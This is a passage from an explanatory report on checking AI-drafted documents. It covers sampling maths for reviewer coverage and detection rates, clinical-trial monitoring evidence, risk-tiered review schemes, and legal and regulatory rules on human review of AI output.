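| 100% | 31% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 77% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 77% | 0.9 | 5.1 |

The share of errors caught is coverage multiplied by the detection rate, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. At 20% coverage, even a perfect reviewer leaves 4.8 errors, only slightly fewer than the 5.1 left by a reviewer who detects 77% of errors. At a detection rate of 31%, the result for figures that broke the reporting rules, a reviewer who checks every claim leaves about as many errors as one who checks 40% of claims with a 77% detection rate.

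The results are averages, so any one sample may do better or worse. The formula holds only if the reviewer correctly fixes every claim they flag. It does not cover omissions, because a missing fact is not one of the 200 claims.

### What a clean sample proves

In practice, a reviewer doesn't know beforehand how many claims are wrong, but can check a random sample and, if it contains no errors, calculate how high the error rate could still be.

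Call the share of wrong claims *p* and the detection rate *d*. The chance that a randomly picked claim is wrong and the reviewer flags it is *p* × *d*, so the chance that it passes is 1 − *pd*. The chance that *n* claims in a row all pass is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below *p*, the reviewer needs a sample so large that this would happen at most one time in twenty if the rate were *p* or higher:

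> (1 − pd)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Detection rate | Claims to check, with no error found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 77% | 388 |
| 31% | 965 |

Dividing 3 by *pd* gives nearly the same answers and is easier to do mentally. Ignoring the detection rate makes the possible error rate look too low. If a reviewer who catches 31% of errors passes 299 claims, the error rate could still be as high as 3.2%. A reviewer who reads only for form has almost no chance of catching a well-disguised error, so no sample is large enough.

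The calculation holds only if the sample contains no errors. A reviewer who catches every error, and who decides before starting to allow for one, needs to check 473 claims instead of 299.

The formula assumes that the sample is random, which rules out checking the first ten pages or the claims that are easiest to look up. It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely, but real errors often aren't independent.

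### A stream of letters and a single report

Suppose a hospital's AI tool writes 500 similar letters a month, with 40 claims each. A random sample of 388 claims is under 2% of the 20,000. If a reviewer who catches 77% of errors finds none in the sample, the hospital can be fairly confident that the tool's error rate is below 1%. If the reviewer finds errors, the hospital can change the tool or have people check more of its letters.

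An error rate just below 1% would still mean almost 200 wrong claims that month, nearly all in letters that nobody checked. Sampling measures how well the tool performs, which is useful when the same tool will write next month's letters, but it corrects very few of the errors in the letters already sent.

In a single report, however, a random sample can easily miss a small number of fabrications. Suppose 2 of the report's 200 claims are fabricated and a reviewer checks 40 at random. The chance that both fabrications are among the 160 unchecked claims is (160/200) × (159/199), or 64%. The sample includes at least one of them 36% of the time and both 4% of the time. If the reviewer detects 77% of the fabrications they check, the chance of flagging at least one falls to 28%.

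If two of a document's 200 claims are wrong, a perfect reviewer would have to check 155 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A reviewer who detects 77% of errors would fall just short of 95% even after checking all 200, because the chance of missing both is 0.23 × 0.23, or 5.3%. If one invented judgment could ruin a court filing, somebody has to open every judgment it cites.

### When errors cluster

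A model that misreads one row of a table may get every figure from that row wrong. A garbled recording can spoil half a clinic note. Because errors can cluster this way, checking many claims from the same document provides less information than the number of claims suggests.

Statisticians usually adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims checked per document and *ρ* measures how alike claims from the same document are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are all right or all wrong together). Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) expected *ρ* to be between 0.033 and 0.09 for patients treated at the same site when they planned the study of clinical trials reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. If *ρ* were in the same range for claims in AI letters, checking all 40 claims in each of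 ten letters would give only as much information as checking about 90 to 175 independent claims, well short of 388.

Taking one claim from each of 388 letters avoids the problem, but the reviewer has to open 388 patient files. Checking a few claims from each of many letters is a reasonable compromise, since finding the record is often most of the work.

Clustering does help reviewers correct errors. At Harrow Vale, the reviewer who finds that 6.1 came from the wrong row should recheck every other figure from the register, because those are now more likely to be wrong than the rest of the draft.

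### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

How much a second reviewer raises the detection rate depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each catches 77% of the errors in the passages they both check, and their misses are unrelated, 5.3% of those errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 23% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 59%. Each reviewer still catches 77% of all errors, but together they miss 8.5%, nearly all of them hard.

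Two reviewers can also miss the same errors because they share an attitude. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, AI enthusiasts missed more errors, so two enthusiasts are likely to miss some of the same ones. Two reviewers who don't know the reporting rules will both accept a figure that breaks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Giving the second reviewer a different task, such as independently checking the key figures, may therefore help, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

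### Choosing which claims to check

A reviewer who has time to check only 40 claims can do better than picking them at random. The two main reasons to choose a claim are that an error in it would do serious harm and that claims of its kind are often wrong. In this made-up breakdown of the 200-claim report, the reviewer's detection rate is 77% in every category.

| Type of claim | Claims | Wrong | Caught by 40 random checks | Caught by 40 targeted checks |
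|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and citations | 15 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Figures the conclusions rest on | 25 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 160 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 6 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The targeted check leaves 2.9 wrong claims, compared with 5.1 for a random check of the same size, and most of those 2.9 are in the part of the report where they matter least. But this advantage depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. If all six were in "everything else", the targeted check would catch none, while the random check would still catch 0.9 on average.

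Clinical trials deal with this by combining targeted checks with a sample of the rest. The plan for a low-risk trial, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain in patients*, requires monitors to verify all the data on consent, eligibility, randomisation, primary endpoints (the main results) and adverse events, and 20% of everything else. Applied to the 200-claim report, that would mean checking the 40 targeted claims and a random 32 of the other 160, or 72 in total. The 32 random checks catch only 0.3 errors on average, but over several reports they can reveal that the reviewer has been targeting the wrong claims.

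An estimate of the overall error rate should leave out the targeted checks unless it weights the groups by size. In the example, 10% of the targeted claims are wrong, compared with 3% of all claims in the report.

Harm and error-proneness don't always go together. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies and found that monitors reported fewer problems in those classified as high-risk, probably because closer regulation had led to better preparation. An organisation might likewise find fewer errors in its board papers than in its routine letters because people draft the board papers more carefully. It should still check the board papers thoroughly, since an error there could do more damage. (How regulators and professions set such tiers is a separate matter.)

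A reviewer who chooses what to check by error rate alone can also miss most of the errors. In the I-SPY COVID trial, which tested drugs for severe COVID-19, verification changed 1.3% of the fields on the health history form but only 0.4% of those on the daily form. The daily form was so much longer that it accounted for 816 of the 1,234 errors. Checking the health history alone would have been efficient, finding about 11% of the errors in about 3% of the fields, but it would have missed the rest.

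### What full verification changed in clinical trials

Clinical trial monitors spent decades comparing nearly every reported value with the patient's file, so trials provide the best available evidence of how much a full check achieves. Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that this work, called source data verification, accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

The largest analysis comes from TransCelerate, a non-profit organisation of drug companies. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed records from 1,168 completed studies by 53 sponsors. Overall, staff corrected 3.7% of the data after sites first entered it. In the median study, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. The other corrections came from automatic software queries and reviews by other staff.

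The researchers identified these corrections mostly by timing. They counted a change if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor had verified that visit's data and no other query explained it, so some changes may have had another cause. They also couldn't separate important data from unimportant data. Most of the team worked for drug companies that would save money by checking less, and the others worked for Medidata, the software company that supplied the records.

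A correction rate of 1.1% could mean that the data were nearly clean or that monitors missed many errors. The true error rate before verification was about 1.4% if monitors caught 77% of the errors, and about 3.5% if they caught 31%. Hamidi and colleagues found no study that had measured the detection rate in absolute terms. They point out that trials must keep calibration records for every measuring device, but not for the people who check the data. They also warn against cutting back on verification without knowing how many critical errors it misses.

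Full verification missed important problems in at least one trial. Tudur Smith and colleagues compared verified with unverified data from 533 patients in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors monitors found were random copying mistakes, and correcting them did not affect the main conclusions. But full verification missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

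More recent evidence comes from the I-SPY COVID trial, which ran without source data verification because monitors could not visit hospitals during the pandemic. It relied instead on a short daily checklist, automatic transfer of some data, and central safety reviews. One of its funders insisted on verification after all the treatment groups had closed. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports what the verification changed for 333 of the 1,111 patients.

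Verification changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. Nine patients' recovery dates changed, typically by two days, and no conclusion about any drug changed. Monitors also had sites file 11 more adverse event forms, but nine of those events were already recorded elsewhere in the trial's data. The other two were a mild heart attack and a serious gastrointestinal bleed. Including travel, meetings and training, the work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 11 minutes and $18 per field.

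Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a trial designed this way doesn't need manual verification. Their evidence supports this for similar trials, with two reservations. The sites and monitors chose which patients to verify and may have chosen those with tidier files. The researchers had also stopped ten of the eleven drug groups because the drug was unlikely to bring a large benefit, and a few wrong recovery dates would matter more in a trial with a close result.

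### Risk-based against intensive monitoring

In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the sites with extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient.

At the risk-adapted sites, monitors confirmed that every patient they reviewed existed and had consented. In trials of intermediate risk, they verified other key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems. They also checked everything for one patient, to find a site's systematic mistakes. In low-risk trials they normally visited each site once. High-risk trials were not eligible, because their risk-adapted plan was almost as intensive as the full one.

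At the end, independent auditors who didn't know how each site had been monitored reviewed 1,618 patients' files. They counted only uncorrected major violations in consent, patient selection, treatment, measurement of the trial's main results, and reporting of serious adverse events.

| | Extensive | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Patients audited | 755 | 863 |
| Patients with a major finding | 64.2% | 59.2% |
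| Visits per site | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The raw percentages can't be compared fairly because some trials had far more violations than others and contributed unequally to the two groups. After adjustment, the difference was −0.04 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), slightly favouring risk-adapted monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Brosteanu and colleagues had decided in advance to accept any difference below 0.60. Extensive monitoring might have reduced the share of patients with a major finding by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as long on site.

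So checking less did not make things measurably worse. But about 60% of patients had a major finding under either approach, so this doesn't show that either approach worked well. Brosteanu and colleagues found no sign that monitoring prevented new violations, and they blame many violations on overcomplicated trial rules. Comparing numbers with a file can't correct violations such as a blood test that wasn't done on time.

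The study allows a rough estimate of how many problems monitors notice. Monitors and auditors had both checked the consent process for 1,402 patients. Monitors reported a problem for 432 of them, and auditors found one for another 76. If all these problems were real, the monitors caught a problem for 432 of 508 patients, or 85%. The true figure is probably lower, since monitors and auditors may have missed some of the same problems.

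Full checking may have had one advantage. Of the serious adverse events that auditors found had been reported late or not at all, 18% had never been reported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it comes from one of many comparisons and the percentages don't account for clustering within sites.

In the median study examined by Sheetz and colleagues, sites entered 11.8% of all adverse events, but only 3.6% of serious ones, within a week after a monitor had verified the data for that visit. They explain that an adverse event nobody entered leaves no blank in the form, so someone may have to read the patient's file to find it. Omissions in AI drafts are the same kind of problem.

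### How well monitors guess where the problems are

Risk-adapted monitoring works best if the extra checks go to the sites that need them. The British TEMPER study (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*) tested whether they do in three large cancer trials. Staff used warning signs such as late forms, numerous data queries or an unusual rate of serious adverse events to decide which sites needed a visit. The researchers paired each of 42 such sites with a similar one with few or no warning signs, and monitors visited both.

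Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the sites with warnings and 81.0% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.3 to 22.5 percentage points, so the warnings may not have helped. Many of the problems were delays in getting patients to sign a new consent form after the side-effect information changed. Excluding these delays, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%, a clear difference. This second analysis was not the main test, but it deserves some weight because a review committee had recommended it before anyone saw the results.

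Reviewers of AI drafts also rely on warning signs, such as a surprising number or an odd phrase, and the evidence for these signs is no better. TEMPER suggests a way to test them by pairing each claim that looks suspicious with a similar one that doesn't, and checking both. If the two groups contain about the same number of errors, the reviewer's suspicions are not a good way to choose what to check.

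Risk-based methods are widely used in trials despite these gaps. In an industry survey reported in *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Adams, Adelfio and colleagues, 2023), 88% of 4,889 trials under way in 2021 used at least one component of risk-based quality management. Published plans seldom explain the choice of monitoring method. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* found that, of 386 trial protocols that described monitoring, only 19 mentioned a risk assessment.

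### From trial data to AI text

Some of this also applies to AI drafts. A sample can reveal a systematic problem about as well as a full check can. In ADAMON, monitors found problems in 62.0% of the patients they fully checked under extensive monitoring and 64.1% under risk-adapted monitoring, which used a smaller sample. Spending hours on unimportant details is wasteful in either setting. If an organisation doesn't know its reviewers' detection rate, it can't tell whether a document in which they found no errors is clean or they missed them.

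The low correction rates in trials do not carry over to AI text. People entered most of the trial data, and their typical mistake was miscopying a real value. A language model can also invent the value, the source or both. Reviewers need far fewer checks to find an error when errors are common. In I-SPY COVID, monitors checked 276 fields for each error they found. In the 200-claim report, where 3% of claims are wrong, a reviewer with a 77% detection rate would find one error for every 43 claims checked. The cost per error in trials is therefore a poor argument against checking AI text.

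Errors in a single letter may still be harmful, even though verification rarely changed a trial's conclusions. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* explains that random errors hardly bias the result of a large randomised trial, much as averaging dilutes mistakes in a systematic review.

ADAMON's main measure was also different, because its auditors counted violations of the trial's rules, many of which could not have been corrected by checking records against a file. A study of AI drafts would need to count the wrong claims that remain after a full check and after a targeted one.

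Trial staff have also found ways to check a whole body of data without opening every file. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, reports stronger evidence for central statistical monitoring, in which staff look for odd patterns across all the data, than for some other types of monitoring. A hospital could do something similar with AI notes, for example by searching for physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations. This works for a stream of similar notes but not for a single report.

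Avoiding copying altogether may take even less work. At I-SPY COVID sites that began transferring laboratory results and medications automatically, the error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29% of fields. The drop is small, and because this is a before-and-after comparison, the sites' growing experience may explain part of it. Similarly, ordinary software could insert the fall rates into an AI draft directly from the register, and the model would write only the text around them. A reviewer would then need to check once that the software reads the right rows, instead of checking every figure in every report.

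## How should the depth of review follow the risk?

The targeted check in the 200-claim report focused the reviewer's time on the claims where an error would do the most harm. An organisation that produces many kinds of document also has to decide which documents to check most closely, often before anyone has written them. Organisations usually do this by sorting documents into risk tiers, but "risk" has several meanings, and a document can be high-risk in one sense and low-risk in another.

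### What counts as risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out one detailed version of this approach in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance combines two ratings. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. *Model influence* is how much the decision rests on the AI's output compared with other evidence.

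In one invented example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. A mistake could kill someone, and the company would rely only on the model to decide who leaves. Both ratings are high, so the overall risk is high too.

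Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to see whether it holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and reduces the overall risk to medium.

Measuring the vials lowers the risk because it produces evidence from outside the model. A human reviewer also produces such evidence by opening the lab result. If the reviewer only reads the AI draft and finds it convincing, the decision depends on the AI's output as much as before. An organisation therefore shouldn't move a document to a lower tier because "a person reviews it" if that person only reviews its form. FDA rules out a related shortcut by telling companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering how they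 use the model.

Another part of risk is whether anyone would notice the error later. If a meeting summary has the wrong room for the next meeting, people will find out when they get there. A false allergy in a patient's record can sit unnoticed for years. The FDA draft mentions detectability only in a footnote, as something some risk tools include. ICH E6(R3), the clinical trial guideline described earlier, gives it more prominence and requires trial sponsors to consider how likely a problem is, how detectable it would be, and how it would affect participants and results.

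Neither document treats reversibility as a separate factor. It deserves its own rating, even though it could be counted as part of severity, because it determines when the check has to happen. A firm can correct an internal web page after a colleague complains, so a late check still does some good. But no one can take back a dose that a nurse has already given, and a firm can't do much about a newspaper story that has quoted its report, so a reviewer needs to catch those errors before the dose is given or the report is released.

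A reasonable way to combine the four ratings is to start from severity, then lower the tier by one step if the decision also rests on evidence from outside the AI or if someone would probably notice an error in time to reverse it. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because a document whose errors could kill someone would be rated as lower risk for being easy to correct on paper.

None of this covers how often the tool is wrong. The FDA draft separates model risk from any risk "intrinsic to the model". A low error rate can still justify checking fewer claims, provided someone has measured it on similar documents.

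### Rules that send the reviewer to the record

The clearest demand for a source check comes from the High Court in London. In June 2025 it ruled on two cases together, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which lawyers had relied on judgments that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious, and the solicitor had taken the research from his client.

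The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. They must do this before using the research in their work, whether to advise a client or argue in court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had done. The standard is no lower for minor cases. Lawyers who fail to check risk anything from public criticism to proceedings for contempt of court.

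American lawyers have more room for judgment. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts may not need to read them all if they have already tested the tool by comparing some of the contracts with their summaries.

That is a source check on a sample, which makes sense for a uniform batch of contracts. But the opinion sets no sample size, and finding no errors in a small sample proves little. The opinion is stricter for court filings, where lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including omissions such as a failure to mention a controlling precedent. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets the binding rules.

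ICH E6(R3), which has applied in the EU since July 2025, combines tiers with a source check. It requires trial procedures to be proportionate to the risks to participants and to the reliability of the results, and its source check concentrates on the most critical data. But the guideline deals with data that hospitals report and has no specific procedure for checking a paragraph that a language model has written about those data.

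### Rules that ask for a person

The FDA draft does not fill that gap. It excludes the use of AI to draft regulatory submissions, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Where the draft does apply, higher risk mainly means stricter performance tests for the model and more documentation, and it has no rule on comparing individual outputs with their sources. The US health department's database still listed it as draft guidance in July 2026, and no final version seems to have followed.

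The FDA has nevertheless enforced existing law against a company that didn't review the documents AI had written for it. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a small Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic drugs. The owner had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the company had sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent hadn't mentioned it.

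According to the letter, the company broke existing manufacturing regulations by failing to review the documents for accuracy and compliance. If it resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter doesn't exempt low-risk outputs or specify how to do the review. The validation error was an omission, so a reviewer would have had to start from the regulations to find it.

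National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review is enough and suggests a standard under which people review less as a tool proves more reliable. Without such a standard, it points out, quality staff who could be blamed if something goes wrong have little reason to review less. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* advises companies to keep audit trails showing that reviewers find and fix gaps. This is sensible, but it is lawyers' advice and goes further than the FDA's letter.

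In Europe, *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The European Commission consulted on it together with PIC/S, a cooperation body of medicines inspectorates. The draft would bar language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose, and could decide whether that requires opening any records.

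The draft sets stricter requirements for other AI models that advise a human operator. If a company has tested such a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their "training and consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records, and for critical processes this may mean reviewing or testing every output. A company may apply the same principles to language models in non-critical work, but doesn't have to.

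In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which companies can test the model less if they test the person more. In his experience, most teams are much better at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Planting known errors would be one way to show that consistency. None of the other rules here requires measuring how well reviewers perform, which is surprising because reviewers miss many planted errors in experiments.

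The ban on language models may not remain in the final text. A consultation in 2025 drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is still considering how to handle responses that favoured allowing the models. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. Bhandari's column, dated 4 November 2026, still describes the text as a draft.

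Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is law but doesn't apply yet, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, disregard it or stop the system. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned worse when the model gave them wrong advice.

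Article 14 does not require a person overseeing a text to compare it with a source record. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Even after those dates, Article 14 would not normally apply to a market report drafted with a chatbot.

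| Rule | Status | What sets the depth of review | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* judgment | In force in England and Wales | No tiers for AI legal research | Source check against authoritative legal sources |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | The tool and the task | Check analysis and citations in court filings; otherwise an appropriate degree of verification |
| ICH E6(R3) | In effect | Importance to participants and results | Source check of critical data; sampling allowed |
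| FDA draft framework | Draft | Model influence and decision consequence | No rule for individual outputs; the company tests the model |
| FDA warning letter | Addressed to one company, under binding regulations | No tiers | Review for accuracy and compliance; method left open |
| PIC/S draft Annex 22 | Draft | How critical the use is and how well the company has tested the model | A qualified person takes responsibility; in some cases reviews every output |
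| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Risk, autonomy and context | A person must be able to oversee the system |

The rules that treat risk in the most detail tend to be the least specific about opening a source record, partly because they cover so many kinds of AI. A system that inspects vials, for example, produces no citations to look up. Legal research is an easier case because the record is usually public and a lawyer can open a judgment in a minute. The EMA and FDA also published joint principles in January 2026, but Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes them as voluntary and high-level. For most office documents, an organisation can therefore satisfy the rules on AI with a review of form, and must decide for itself whether to do more.

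### How practitioners set their tiers

Medical writers, who prepare the documents that drug companies send to regulators, have begun to discuss tiers of their own. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck* summarises a talk that Joshua Kim gave at a medical writers' conference in 2026. Someone who has written a long clinical trial report knows by the end why the numbers look the way they do. Someone reviewing an AI draft has to reconstruct that understanding, and Kim argues that this takes up most of the time the AI saves.

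Kim recommends deciding in advance which texts get a full review and which get a spot-check. The ethics section of a trial report is mostly standard wording and would count as low-risk. The clinical overview, which interprets the evidence on a drug, needs close reading. He also recommends assigning drafting and verification to different people, and using checklists written for AI's typical errors, such as misread source data and wrongly defined endpoints.

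Standard wording makes errors in the ethics section less likely, but they can still do harm. If the draft names the wrong version of the consent form, a regulator may reasonably ask what the participants agreed to. A spot-check of that section should cover the few details that change from trial to trial, such as committee names, approval dates and form versions, and could skip the boilerplate.

Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, describes a simpler division from internal auditing. She assigns a quick check to low-stakes internal work, such as a summary of a team discussion, and careful hands-on validation to anything that goes to a stakeholder or informs a key decision or a final audit report. Her tiers depend on where the text is going, which is useful because people usually know this before they start.

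The accounting firm Forvis Mazars sets a higher minimum. Accounting Today reports that the firm's staff must compare AI outputs with the source materials and the relevant professional standards before using them to support a client engagement. An experienced professional then decides how much further the review must go, based on the risk. Denny Ard of the firm says it does not tolerate skipping the review but accepts that reviewers will sometimes miss things. The professional must be able to defend the content to a regulator or in court as if they had written it without AI.

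This minimum seems right for anything that leaves the organisation or supports a decision. It would be excessive for a list of team lunch ideas, which the firm's rule doesn't cover. But a policy of this kind leaves each reviewer to decide how much to check. Two experienced auditors could compare the same ten-page memo with its sources, one checking every figure and the other only three, and both could believe they had followed the rule.

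None of these accounts includes outcome data, and no study appears to have compared the harm that remains after tiered review of AI text with the harm that remains when every document gets the same review. The nearest evidence is the ADAMON trial, in which risk-adapted monitoring of clinical trials did about as well as extensive monitoring. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials and didn't involve AI text.

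### One scheme, three outputs

The scheme below applies the four parts of risk to three documents. The coverage figures are judgments, and no regulator prescribes them.

| | Internal meeting summary | Published market report | Patient safety narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low: confusion and wasted work | Medium: clients misjudge a market | High: a regulator misjudges a drug's dangers |
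| Reliance on the AI text | Low: participants remember the meeting | High: most readers see nothing else | High: few readers will open the patient's file |
| Would anyone notice an error? | Usually, within days | Sometimes, often an outsider | Rarely |
| Can it be undone? | Yes | Partly: old copies keep circulating | Often not |
| Coverage | All decisions, names, deadlines and sums of money | All quotations, citations and key figures; a random 20% of the rest | Every claim, plus a search of the file for omissions |
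| Who checks | Someone who attended | An analyst who didn't draft it | A physician or drug safety specialist who didn't draft it |
| Independent check? | No | For the key figures | For dates, doses, test results and outcome |
| Evidence kept | Name, date and items checked | Table of claims, tied to the published version | Table of claims, the reviewer's own timeline, signed final version |

For the meeting summary, a participant compares perhaps a dozen items with the recording or their own notes and reads the rest to see that it makes sense. This takes a few minutes. Sending the summary to everyone who attended gives a second chance to catch mistakes, though attendees are more likely to notice wrong statements than missing ones. The summary should list the items the participant has checked, because somebody may want to quote it later.

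If the market report is the 200-claim report from the earlier example, the scheme requires 72 checks. At five minutes each, they take six hours, compared with nearly 17 hours to check every claim. For the independent check of the key figures, the analyst gets a list of questions to answer from the filings, such as what a company's revenue from batteries was in 2025.

A patient safety narrative is a short account of one trial participant's serious adverse event. Regulators use it to judge whether the drug was to blame, so the order of events matters a great deal. In an invented example, an AI draft says that a participant's liver enzymes rose twelve days after the first dose. The lab record shows a high value on day twelve, but it also shows one from the day before the first dose. The draft reports the day-twelve result accurately, yet makes the drug look responsible for a problem that began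 before the participant took it.

A reviewer who starts from the draft could check only day twelve in the patient's file. The scheme therefore has the reviewer build a timeline from the file before opening the draft, covering the doses, test results, other medicines and outcome. This is slow, but a narrative is usually short. If the file looks wrong, the reviewer asks the hospital to explain rather than quietly adjusting the text. The timeline is kept with the table of claims as evidence that someone read the record before the draft.

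More specific rules for such documents may be on the way. The EMA minutes mention planned guidance on AI in drug safety monitoring, with a public consultation in 2027. In an early survey, regulators and companies identified human oversight as the most critical topic.

### Objections to tiering

Risk depends more on the individual claim than on the document it appears in. A summary of a routine meeting may contain one sentence about a change to a drug dose. If the document's risk tier alone decides the depth of review, that sentence gets the same brief check as the rest of the summary. A better approach is to use the tier as a minimum and also check doses, allergies, legal deadlines and sums above a set limit against the source wherever they appear. Software can flag most of these claims, but it will miss some, and a claim can be dangerous without containing a number or a drug name, so some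 high-risk claims would still get only the minimum review.

Text can also move from a lower-risk document to a higher-risk one. For example, someone copies a market-size figure from a meeting summary into the published report, where it looks like a finding. Hardly anyone would recheck it, because it came from "our own notes". A claim copied into a higher tier therefore needs the same check as a new claim in that tier, against the original record rather than the document it was copied from. People will only do this if they can see a claim's history, which is a good reason to keep the table of claims with the text.

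Keeping track of versions matters even when nobody copies anything. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, describes a Florida case in which a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. This takes little effort and would help in every tier.

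A harder objection to tiers based on the harm from one document is that small errors add up. Suppose an organisation produces 2,000 meeting summaries a year, one in three contains an error, and each error wastes an hour of somebody's time. The errors then waste about 667 hours a year. If a ten-minute check of every summary catches 77% of the errors, it takes 333 hours and saves 513, so it is worth doing even though no single summary seems to need it. A 20-minute check would take 667 hours, which is more than it saves, so it isn't worth doing. An organisation should do this calculation for any output it produces in bulk.

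Errors in a low tier can also share a cause, and some of them may then be serious. Bhandari advised a drug company whose AI tool sorted manufacturing problems into low, medium and high risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A later review compared the results by site and found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool searched for words such as "sterile" and, when it didn't find them, rated some high-risk problems as low or medium.

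In that company, an AI had assigned the tiers, and they were wrong. Anyone who lets software decide how carefully people should review its output runs the same risk. Each month, reviewers can give a few randomly chosen low-tier documents the full high-tier check. Someone can also look at how the tiers are distributed across sites, teams and document types. The company in Bhandari's example now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

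Finally, people may move work into a lower review tier to meet a deadline. For example, a manager whose report is due within the hour has a reason to reclassify it as an internal document. None of the sources here measures how often this happens, but it very likely does, since lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell skipped checks that their firm's rules plainly required. An organisation can make it harder by fixing the tier when it commissions the work, and by requiring someone without a stake in the deadline to approve any downgrade and record the reason. If most downgrades happen in the last week of a quarter, the organisation has a staffing problem that it needs to address separately from its review policy.

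The quality staff whom National Law Review describes might instead put everything in the top tier to protect themselves. Unless they get more time, they will check more documents less carefully, and meeting summaries will take time away from safety narratives. So it makes sense to count upgrades too, and to keep the top tier small enough that reviewers can do what it requires.

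## What can people still verify when AI produces more than they can read?

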